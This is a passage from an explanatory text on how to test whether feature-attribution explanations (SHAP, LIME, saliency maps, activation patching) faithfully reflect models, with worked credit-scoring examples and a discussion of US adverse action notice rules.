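Other tests need only a list of the features that the explanation names. DeYoung and colleagues, in *ERASER* (2019), defined two of them for models that classify text. They deleted the named words, or deleted everything else, and measured how far the model's probability for its original answer fell:

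Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the named features)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the named features)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the real reasons should lower the score a lot. It should also have low sufficiency, despite the name, because the score should stay high when only those reasons are kept. For the lender, removing a mark means setting it to 0.

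| Features named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 35 | 40 | 10 | 65 |
| Short history | 50 | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Late payment and high card use | 35 | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| Late payment and short history | 10 | 65 | 35 | 40 |

Removing late payment lowers the score by 40 points and removing short history lowers it by only 25, so late payment is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. But keeping only late payment lowers the score by 65 points and keeping only short history lowers it by 40, so short history is better by sufficiency. The two measures also give different results for pairs of features. Late payment and short history are the better pair by comprehensiveness, and late payment and high card use are the better pair by sufficiency.

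Which explanation has the lower infidelity depends largely on which changes the tester makes to the input. If the tester removes one mark at a time, the attribution 40, 40, 25 predicts every drop exactly. The Shapley values predict a drop of 20 for late payment and 20 for high card use, when the true drop is 40 for each, which gives an infidelity of 267. If the tester instead removes all three marks at once, the Shapley values correctly predict a drop of 65, while the other attribution predicts 105, for an infidelity of 1,600. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the best explanation is the list of individual drops when the tester removes single features, and the Shapley values when the tester removes sets of features with a particular weighting.

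Two further tests suit inputs such as income that can vary by small amounts. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explanation methods, call them the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and on unimportant features (PGU). The tester adds a little random noise to some features, producing altered cases x′, and averages the size of the change in the output:

PGI = average size of f(x) − f(x′), with noise only in the top-ranked features

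PGU = average size of f(x) − f(x′), with noise only in the others

If an explanation is faithful, small changes to the inputs it ranks as important should change the model's prediction a lot (a high PGI), and small changes to the other inputs should change it little (a low PGU). Agarwal and colleagues ran both tests on home-equity credit data with 23 inputs. They used logistic regression, so they could also compare each explanation's ranking of the inputs with the model's actual weights.

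| Method | Rank correlation with the weights | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.098 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input rises slightly. On these figures, SHAP, a widely used method, is hardly better than random numbers, but Lundberg and Lee's formula suggests that this isn't a fault in SHAP. For a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with an exactly average debt ratio gets 0 for it, however heavily the model weighs debt. The benchmark tests whether methods find large weights, but SHAP values also depend on how far the applicant is from the average.

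### Why the tests disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega trace the conflict between faithfulness tests to three choices involved in every such test. The tester must choose which altered cases to run through the model (the comparison), which changes in the output count in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and how to combine the results, usually by averaging. They call the whole formula the faithfulness functional and express eight published tests in its terms.

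Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score drops when the features named in the explanation are removed from an applicant's data, and a large drop counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency keeps only the named features, and a score that remains high counts in the explanation's favour. Infidelity alters the applicant's data in many ways, penalises the gap between the drop predicted by the explanation and the actual drop each time, and averages the penalties.

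Everyone involved agrees that a faithful explanation represents the model accurately. But an explanation must make a definite claim before its accuracy can be tested, and the words "late payment" alone don't make one. They could mean that the applicant's score would have been much lower without the late payment, which is true. They could also mean that a late payment is enough for a high score, which is false, since an applicant with only that mark scores 10. Asking for faithfulness doesn't specify which claim to test. Shanklin and colleagues also constructed a model with four yes-or-no inputs and three explanations of the same output, each of which ranked first on a different measure (infidelity, comprehensiveness or sufficiency).

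They propose choosing the test according to what the explanation is for, and they work this out for the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. An applicant deciding which entry in her file to dispute needs to know what the decision would be without it, so comprehensiveness is the more relevant test. A doctor deciding whether one shadow on a scan justifies a biopsy may care more about sufficiency.

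Other researchers think some of the tests themselves are flawed. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, which applied the reliability checks that psychologists use on questionnaires to tests of saliency maps and found that the tests did not all measure the same thing.

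*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) gives an example in which PGI fails. The model has two inputs and outputs 1 whenever the first is above 0, ignoring the second. When both inputs equal 2, the correct explanation names the first, but PGI did not clearly rank it above an explanation naming the second. A little noise around 2 almost never takes the first input below 0, so the output almost always stays the same whichever input the tester disturbs. More noise made the results unstable.

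Both sides seem to be right about different cases. Every number in the lender's table is exact, so better measurement wouldn't remove the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the two-input example, the question has one correct answer and the test misses it. The functional is good for exposing the first kind of problem but won't catch the second, because a badly designed test also has a comparison, an assessment and an average. An auditor should therefore try a test on a small model with a known answer before using it on a bank's model. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of such trials for explanation methods, notes that most measures show only roughly how methods compare with each other, because nobody knows the correct attributions for real models.

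A pass-or-fail test can go wrong in the same way. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), an explanation passes if changing its top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing its bottom-ranked one. The Shapley values for the denied applicant follow the Shapley formula correctly but fail this test, because removing short history, the top-ranked feature, moves the score by 25, while removing late payment, the bottom-ranked one, moves it by 40.

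### Applicants who could not exist

All of these tests run the model on altered cases, and some alterations produce cases that could not exist. Suppose the lender adds a fourth input, the number of late payments in the past year, and the applicant has two. If a tester sets "late payment" to 0 but leaves the count at two, the inputs contradict each other. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output could be almost anything. A drop in the score might mean that late payment mattered, or only that the inputs were contradictory.

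Removing part of an image or text can also produce an input unlike any real one. A chest X-ray with a grey square in the middle doesn't resemble any in a hospital's archive, and a sentence with its key words deleted may no longer be grammatical. Removing pixels at random removes too little information, because the neighbouring pixels reveal most of what was there, so Yeh and colleagues preferred to remove whole squares.

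SHAP can avoid impossible cases by averaging the scores of real people who share the applicant's known values, instead of setting the missing inputs to fixed values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the inputs are independent of one another, which they rarely are in a credit file.

The realistic version has a serious flaw: it can assign points to an input that the model never uses. Suppose the lender's data include postcodes, the model ignores them, and everyone with a short history lives in one postcode. The postcode would then be as informative as the history, so the method would split short history's points equally between the two. An applicant told that her postcode counted against her would reasonably suspect discrimination. For checking what a model did with someone's data, realism matters less than correctly identifying the inputs the model used, so the version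 with fixed values is safer as long as the tester avoids contradictions like the one above.

Retraining is another way to deal with unrealistic inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester deletes from every image the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model on the damaged images, and measures how much less accurate it is than the original. Because the new model is trained on damaged images, they are no longer unlike its training data. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

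That result counts against those methods, but ROAR measures something slightly different from faithfulness. If two inputs carry the same information, the new model can use the remaining one without losing accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on the deleted one. The test also averages over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether one applicant's explanation is right. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their functional because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

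### Does the explanation stay the same?

People expect similar cases to have similar explanations. Yeh and colleagues measure this with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution that a small change in the case can produce:

Max-sensitivity = largest size of φ(y) − φ(x), for all cases y within distance r of x

A useless explanation method can get a perfect score on this measure. For example, a method that gives every applicant the same explanation, "late payment: 20, high card use: 20, short history: 25", has a max-sensitivity of 0.

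Agarwal and colleagues use a relative version, which divides the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the inputs. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, again with logistic regression, random numbers scored 12.84 on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. SHAP scored 10.01 and LIME 9.59. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference case to the applicant, scored −0.78. Part of the gap between Integrated Gradients and the other two methods probably arises because SHAP and LIME rely on random samples, so repeat runs on the same applicant can give slightly different answers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already described this uncertainty in LIME.

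Lenders also retrain their models, and an explanation that changes with every retraining would be hard to defend to a regulator. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, used the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts from 2005 to train 100 models of the same type, with the same settings but different random seeds. The models were almost equally good, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. For each one, Lin and Wang ranked 79 features by their total SHAP values over all accounts, ignoring plus and minus signs. They then measured agreement with Kendall's W:

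W = 12S / [ m² (n³ − n) ]

m is the number of rankings (100), n is the number of features (79), and S measures how far the features' rank totals spread around their average. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every feature has the same total.

W was 0.9775, which is very close to perfect agreement. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. But features in the middle of the list moved a good deal. One of them, which records that the customer carried over a balance in August 2005, had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. W stays high despite this movement because the very important and very unimportant features hardly change rank.

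These rankings cover the whole portfolio, so they don't show how often an individual applicant's main reasons would change. A refused applicant's third or fourth reason could easily come from the middle of the ranking, where ranks are unstable. Lin and Wang therefore advise extra scrutiny before a lender relies on a feature whose rank is unstable.

SHAP explanations can shift like this and still be faithful, because two equally accurate models can use different features. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* includes a test that can check whether the difference comes from the models. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well. When the explanations of two of them name different top features, the tester changes each of those features in the inputs to both models. If each model responds more strongly to the feature its own explanation ranked first, the explanations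 differ because the models do. The test would suit Lin and Wang's 100 models well.

### Saliency maps in medical imaging

A saliency map that highlights the right organ can quickly win doctors' trust without reflecting what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned, and drawing the maps again. A map that depends on the model should then change completely. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's last image-processing layer, passed. Guided backpropagation, which produces especially crisp pictures, gave much the same map as before because it was mostly tracing the edges in the image, which it could do without a trained model.

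Passing only shows that a saliency map depends on the model in some way. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps highlight the disease. They compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of abnormality, and used outlines by other radiologists as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

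This is good evidence against using the maps to locate disease, but it is ambiguous about whether they are faithful to the model. A map can miss the tumour because it misrepresents the model or because the model relied on another part of the image. If a network recognises sick patients by a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, a faithful map will highlight the corner and score zero against the radiologists' outlines. The hospital most needs to see maps like this, because they reveal that the model is relying on something other than signs of disease. *ERASER* draws the same distinction for text, between explanations that people find plausible and explanations that reflect what the model relied on. A tester could check whether a map is faithful by blurring the highlighted region and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

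Later work has mostly added to the doubts. In *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) altered chest X-rays so slightly that radiologists had trouble spotting the changes. These alterations could change either a model's prediction or its saliency map with little or no change to the other. A sensible-looking map therefore gives a doctor little reason to place more trust in the diagnosis.

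### What an attribution cannot reveal

The tests so far show that particular explanations fail on particular models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves a more general limit on SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods. In the worst case, someone who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess at practical questions, such as whether an applicant's score would rise or fall if she used a little more of her card limit.

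Two models can give the same attribution but respond differently when an applicant changes an input. Suppose card use is the only input to a risk score. The reference profile uses none of its card limit and scores 10, and the applicant uses 80% of hers and scores 50. In both models, the attribution to card use must be 40, the difference between the scores. In the first model, the score rises steadily from 10 to 50, so she can lower it by using less of her limit. In the second, it rises to 60 at 60% card use and then falls steadily to 50 at 80%. If she took the attribution as advice to use less and cut her use to 70%, her score would rise to 55.

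The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The attribution is complete, which means that the shares add up to the difference from the reference.
- It is also linear, so in a model without interactions each input gets the share it would have on its own.
- The model can have a flexible shape away from the applicant, as neural networks can.
- The reference includes cases outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
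- The inputs can take many values.

The result doesn't apply to the invented lender, whose inputs are all yes or no, or to linear models, whose output changes at a constant rate with each input. It also concerns the worst case over all possible models, and attributions might be more reliable for real ones. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and testing whether attributions predicted the effect of small changes to the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

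They advise skipping the attribution and running the model on the changes of interest, which can take many runs. In one of their examples, testing whether ten pixels matter takes about 20,000 runs to have an over 90% chance of detecting an effect. For a question about one applicant's card use, a few dozen runs would usually be plenty. A refused applicant can't run this test, because it requires access to the model and the applicant has only the explanation.

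*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving shares to groups of features instead of single ones. In the lender's case, late payment and high card use become one reason worth 40 points, and short history becomes another worth 25. Removing the pair lowers the score by 40 and removing short history lowers it by 25, so the pair is better by comprehensiveness. Keeping only the pair loses 25 points and keeping only short history loses 40, so the pair is also better by sufficiency. The two measures no longer conflict because the features in one group don't interact with those in the other. With 46 inputs, though, somebody first has to find out which of the 1,035 pairs interact.

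## Do the reasons lenders give match their models?

A US lender that turns down an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. This duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, lawmakers wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they could improve their record or correct an error in it. A notice serves neither aim if it names reasons that the model didn't use.

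### What the notice must contain

Regulation B sets the detailed rules, and the CFPB, the federal consumer finance agency, publishes an official interpretation of them. The stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender that uses a scoring system must include every factor that was a principal reason. The rules don't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

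The interpretation gives two example methods for choosing reasons and allows others. In the first, the lender works out the average points for each factor among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, then names the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The second uses the averages among all applicants. Both methods are just subtraction if the lender has an ordinary points table. The invented lender can't apply either method directly, because its formula multiplies late payment by high card use and gives neither factor points of its own.

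Lenders usually group related model inputs and translate them into reason codes, the standard phrases that applicants see, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), they do this to make notices easier to understand and to protect proprietary information. A notice can therefore be wrong because the lender picked the wrong inputs or translated the right ones badly. Ticking a reason on a standard form doesn't satisfy Regulation B's notice requirement if the lender used a different factor, according to the notes on the regulation's sample forms (reproduced by CustomsMobile).

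In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB said that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms. In the 2022 circular, it also reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of any method they use to approximate a model. The agency withdrew both circulars in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation stayed the same.

A CFPB rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 changed parts of Regulation B, but not the notice duty. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule abolished the "effects test" (under which a policy could count as discriminatory because of its results), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. The notice may now matter more because, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), the agency will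 no longer use statistical disparities to identify discrimination under the Act.

### A test of the vendors' tools

Lenders with complex models often buy software that picks out the inputs behind each refusal. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested such software from seven companies: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran the study jointly, with funding from Mastercard's charitable centre, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures. They first published results in April 2022 and updated them in July 2023.

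Four models predicted credit card default from the credit bureau records of people who had applied for a card in 2011 and 2012. The two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs. The two complex ones, a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network, used 652. The complex models were more accurate, with AUCs of 0.871 and 0.860, compared with 0.820 and 0.802 for the simple ones.

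The researchers then drew 3,000 people whose risk of default was above 10% in the boosted-tree model, and treated them as refused. The task was to identify, with each tool, the four inputs that best accounted for the refusal for each person and each model. Five of the companies completed this task, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

They had no known correct answers to compare against, so they tested fidelity, their word for faithfulness, in two indirect ways. First, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If the model would approve this "nearest neighbour", something other than the four inputs must have mattered. Second, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour, as far as the data allowed, and checked whether the predicted risk fell below 10%. The first test resembles sufficiency because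 it keeps the named inputs, and the second resembles comprehensiveness because it removes them.

| How the tool chose four inputs | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Applicants approved after changes, complex models | Applicants approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values (4 tools) | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
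| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

A faithful tool should have a low figure in the neighbour columns and a high one in the others. On the complex models, the four tools that picked the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values did far better than the LIME tools, which were barely better than random choice. All four also passed a harder check, in which changing the inputs they named lowered the predicted risk more than changing the inputs most closely correlated with those. This check matters because a tool that named an input the model ignored would still do well on the neighbour test if that input was closely correlated with one the model used.

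For the logistic regression, whether SHAP or LIME ranks higher depends on the test. SHAP did better on the test that used neighbours, but LIME did better when the researchers changed the inputs. LIME tends to pick inputs with large weights, and changing those moves the score a lot.

Two other tools used SHAP but ranked inputs by absolute value, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk. With these tools, about a fifth of the neighbours would have been approved on the complex models. This is probably because such a ranking can list something in the applicant's favour, such as a long record of repayment, as a reason for refusing her. Two of the three LIME tools also used absolute values, so their poor results aren't entirely due to LIME. A lender could buy software advertised as using SHAP and still send out bad reasons because of this one setting.

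The results are good evidence that accurate reasons are possible for complex models, but they don't show that lenders' notices are accurate. The models were less polished than the ones lenders use, and the results don't identify the vendors. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so they couldn't test the translation into reason codes.

### Agreement after grouping

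Blattner and colleagues also measured how many of the same inputs two tools named for the same applicant and model. Two tools that used the largest positive SHAP values agreed on an average of 2.4 of their four inputs on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. The overall averages imply that a SHAP tool and a LIME tool shared, on average, only about a third of one input on the complex models.

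Some of the disagreement between explanation tools matters little. A complex model may have separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and these are usually correlated. If one tool identifies the 30-day input and another the 60-day one, the applicant learns much the same thing from either. Grouping all three inputs under "late mortgage payments" removes this disagreement.

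The researchers grouped the inputs in three ways. The first used 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or credit limit, the second used four types of loan product, and the third combined the two into 56 categories. The table shows the average number of reasons, out of four, that two tools shared on the complex models.

| Pair of tools | Separate inputs | 56 categories | 14 categories | 4 categories |
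|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both used largest positive SHAP values | 1.79 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
| Both used LIME | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.41 |

Blattner and colleagues conclude that grouping and correlations account for most of the disagreement among the better tools. Their figures support this only for the coarsest grouping. When each input was counted separately, two good SHAP tools disagreed on 2.21 reasons out of four. Grouping the inputs into the 14 categories reduced that to 1.75, and only grouping by the four product types removed more than half of the disagreement. The 14 categories kept mild, moderate and severe lateness separate, so a single code for late payment would probably have raised agreement further.

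Coarse categories also produce agreement by chance, because two tools that each name four inputs will often match when there are only four categories. Grouping raised agreement between LIME tools too, from 0.31 to 2.41, although most of their choices had done badly on the fidelity tests. Agreement between two grouped lists therefore doesn't prove that either is right. Telling an applicant that the problem was "credit cards" is also not much help.

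The study's check on correlations is more convincing because it includes a random benchmark. The inputs that two good SHAP tools listed in the same position had an average correlation of 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 17 for randomly chosen pairs and 13 for LIME tools. Part of the 45 probably comes from cases where both tools listed the same input, which would count as 100.

Changing the model altered the reasons more than changing the tool did. For the same applicant, the reasons the good SHAP tools produced for the boosted trees and for the larger neural network overlapped by only 30%, or an average of 1.2 reasons out of four. Someone refused by two lenders using different models could therefore receive two accurate notices that give quite different reasons.

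### Reasons that don't work as advice

An applicant who gets four reasons is likely to treat them as a list of things to fix. The law doesn't require the reasons to serve as such a list, but Blattner and colleagues tested whether they could. They asked the companies for a realistic path to approval within 12 months for each of the 3,000 people, ideally with no more than four changes. They also gave the companies data on how much each input usually changes in a year.

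| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants approved after them | Changes larger than any seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The most successful tool for the boosted trees got 98% of applicants approved, but it changed an average of 235 inputs. In a model with hundreds of inputs, each has only a small effect, so changing four rarely gets an applicant over the threshold.

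These figures may be too pessimistic. An applicant who pays down her cards improves several inputs at once, including her current balance, her average balance and her highest use of the limit, but the tools often changed inputs one at a time. The sample also included people far from approval, whom no realistic plan could help within a year. But someone who pays off a card with a personal loan may gain less than the model's response to the card balance alone suggests.

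For about a third of applicants, the reasons a company gave for the refusal shared no inputs with its path to approval. A notice that lists the main causes of a refusal is therefore a poor substitute for recourse, meaning something the applicant can do to get a different decision. If lenders had to provide both, they would probably need two separate lists.

### A bank's method for choosing reasons

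Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a method designed for these notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. In 2026, Shanklin and colleagues examined which of the method's design choices the law supports.

The method first sorts related inputs into groups that match reasons a lender could give, such as credit history. The lender then chooses an approved reference profile and measures the gap between the profile's score and the applicant's. Both scores are logarithms of the odds of default, the same scale as the totals in the pneumonia model. The method uses Shapley values to divide the gap among the groups, replacing whole groups instead of single inputs, and reports the groups with the largest shares.

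The two choices that affect the result most are the reference profile and how the method divides effects that arise only when two factors coincide. Shanklin and colleagues think the law fairly clearly supports a reference close to the passing score. The notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and the first official example uses people at or just above the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

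The invented lender shows how much this matters. Its denied applicant scores 75, and the lender approves anyone who scores 45 or below. The best passing score is 10, for an applicant with no marks. The passing score closest to the denied applicant's is 35, which three kinds of applicant share.

| Reference profile | Score | Late payment | High card use | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 10 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
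| Short history only | 35 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Late payment and short history | 35 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| High card use and short history | 35 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Short history ranks first, with 25 points, when the applicant is compared with the spotless profile. It scores 0 in a comparison with any applicant who only just passed, because they all have short histories too. Averaging the three near-threshold rows gives 20 for late payment, 20 for high card use and 0 for short history. If the lender raised its threshold to 55, the closest passing applicant would have a late payment and high card use but a long history, and short history would account for the whole 25-point gap. Reasons based on a near-threshold reference therefore depend on the threshold the lender uses to decide, while those based on the spotless profile are the same at either threshold.

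### Two sets of approved applicants

A real lender can compare a refused applicant with many different people who narrowly passed, and the choice among them can also change the reasons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, a study by Sudjianto and Burakov from October 2026, tested this with five datasets of simulated credit records. In each dataset, it compared each of 400 refused applicants with two sets of 50 people who had narrowly passed. One set was a random sample, and the other contained the people most similar to the applicant, meaning those whom the model's decision trees most often sorted into the same final groups.

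Switching from one set of references to the other changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the same references but replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only about 7%. A lender could therefore have an excellent model, calculate its Shapley values exactly and use only near-passing references, and still have two defensible leading reasons for about a third of its refusals.

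In the most extreme case of its kind, an applicant had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of her card limit. Late payment was the leading reason when she was compared with random references, because they also used 53% of their limits on average but far fewer of them had been late. When she was compared with similar references, card use became the leading reason, because all of them had been late too but they used only 27% of their limits.

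The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet in the random comparison the age of her file ranked second among the reasons against her. Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built the simulated formula so that it assigns less risk to heavy card use in a young file. A notice saying "length of credit history" would have described the model accurately, but she would almost certainly have concluded that her history was too short. Blattner and colleagues note that the rules don't require a lender to say whether a value was too high or too low.

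Grouping inputs needs similar care. Sudjianto and Burakov keep card balance, limit and utilization together because utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one alone would create an impossible record. But a large share for the group doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. Lenders also can't always add up the SHAP values for single inputs, because the sum can differ from the value for the group as a whole.

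### Which reason is the principal one?

The invented lender seems to have a stronger case for naming late payment and high card use than for naming short history. Removing either of the first two would lower the applicant's score to 35 and get her the loan, while a longer history would lower it only to 50, which is still too high. Short history did add 25 points, so a notice could truthfully mention it as a factor in her score. But it isn't a principal reason for the refusal, and listing it first would encourage her to wait when she should be checking whether the late payment on file is real.

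This lender could list all three marks and avoid the problem. A lender with many inputs has to leave most of them out, so how it handles combined effects can determine which reasons the applicant sees. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short history and high card use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to short history and high card use, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender had the wrong figure for card use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for the mistake.

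One way to rank factors is by how much the score falls when each is corrected alone. This method fails when a penalty applies to anyone with *either* of two marks. An applicant with both would keep the penalty after correcting one, so neither mark would count as a reason, even though together they caused the penalty. Shapley values handle this case better because they assign half the penalty to each mark.

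Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't settle how to divide combined effects. The official interpretation requires lenders to give accurate principal reasons, but doesn't define "principal" as having the largest share of a gap in scores. They think the goal of helping people find errors and shortfalls is a good reason to question the Shapley ranking, but not enough to show what should replace it.

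A lender could instead disclose the combination of factors, such as by saying that late payment mattered because card use was also high. FinRegLab warns that if a notice said late mortgage payments counted heavily because the mortgage was large, the applicant might rush to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans. That is a reason to word such notices carefully and test them on people, but the standard codes can mislead applicants too.

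### What bank supervisors ask

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands its model well enough to rely on it. As FinRegLab described it in 2023, US guidance on model risk expected banks to analyse whether a model used "conceptually sound" relationships in the data and whether it would keep working when economic conditions changed. The guidance set out broad principles and, unlike the notice duty, didn't apply to nonbank lenders.

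Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, issued Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. The guideline takes effect in May 2027, covers AI and machine learning models, and applies to insurers as well as banks.

Some of the tools that Blattner and colleagues tested can also help with this wider task. When the researchers applied the credit models to data from a different period, some tools identified inputs that accounted for a significant part of the change in predictions, but others did no better than choosing inputs at random. No single tool was best at everything, so a bank that has tested a tool for use in refusal notices would need to test it again for model risk.

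A supervisor could also use the neighbour test on real notices. The lender would take a sample of refused applicants, find approved people who match them on all the inputs behind the stated reasons, and explain why each pair got different decisions. This would test the reason codes as well as the software, and the supervisor wouldn't have to examine the model.

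## Can a decision be traced inside a neural network?

The neighbour test, like the other tests so far, changes a model's inputs and compares its outputs, so it can't always show how the model got from one to the other. Two credit models might produce matching scores for every applicant a tester tries, even though one relies on income and the other on an internal estimate of ethnicity that happens to track income in those cases. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to tell such models apart by finding which parts of the calculation produced the decision. SHAP, by contrast, approximates a model from the outside, as *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) points out.

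A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers coming into it by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations are different for every case. A feature is a pattern of activations, which may involve one neuron or many, that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a late payment or fluid around the lungs.

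### Reading a concept from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. To test whether a credit model's activations contain the applicant's gender, a researcher runs several thousand applications through the model and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains the probe to predict gender using some of the applications and measures its accuracy on the rest.

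The accuracy of a probe that predicts gender from a network's activations means little without a control. If 70% of the applicants are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 70% of the time. A flexible probe can also learn a pattern that the network never extracted. One control is to give every occupation an arbitrary label and train an identical probe to predict the labels. If the first probe scored 92% on gender and the second scored 88% on the arbitrary labels, most of the first probe's success would come from its own ability to learn. If the second scored only 55%, the 92% would be much better evidence that gender is easy to read from the activations.

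A network's activations can contain information that the network did not use in its decision. An applicant's first name, for example, can leave a trace in the activations simply because it was on the form. To find out whether the trace affected the decision, someone has to change the trace and run the rest of the network again.

### Swapping one activation for another

Activation patching traces a decision by copying activations from one run of a network into another. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the standard version, which copies activations from a "clean" run into a "corrupted" one.

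Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a neural network that estimates the risk of default. In the clean run, an applicant with a late payment gets a score of 0.8. In the corrupted run, a researcher removes the late payment from the application, and the score falls to 0.2. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run but replaces the activations at one place in a middle layer with those from the clean run, and the score rises to 0.65.

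Share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.65 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.6 = 75%

Restoring the activations at that one place therefore brings back 75% of the late payment's effect. A place further along the same route might also restore 75%, because the same signal passes through both. The shares can thus add up to more than 100%, and the rest of the network can account for more than 25%.

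The threshold determines whether 75% is enough to explain the decision. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.5, the patch alone turns an approval into a refusal. If the threshold is 0.7, the approval stands, so something else in the network must have contributed to the original refusal.

A patch can also mislead by creating a state that the network would not reach on its own. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) warns that changing a single direction in the activations may alter a model's behaviour without revealing how the model normally arrives at its output.

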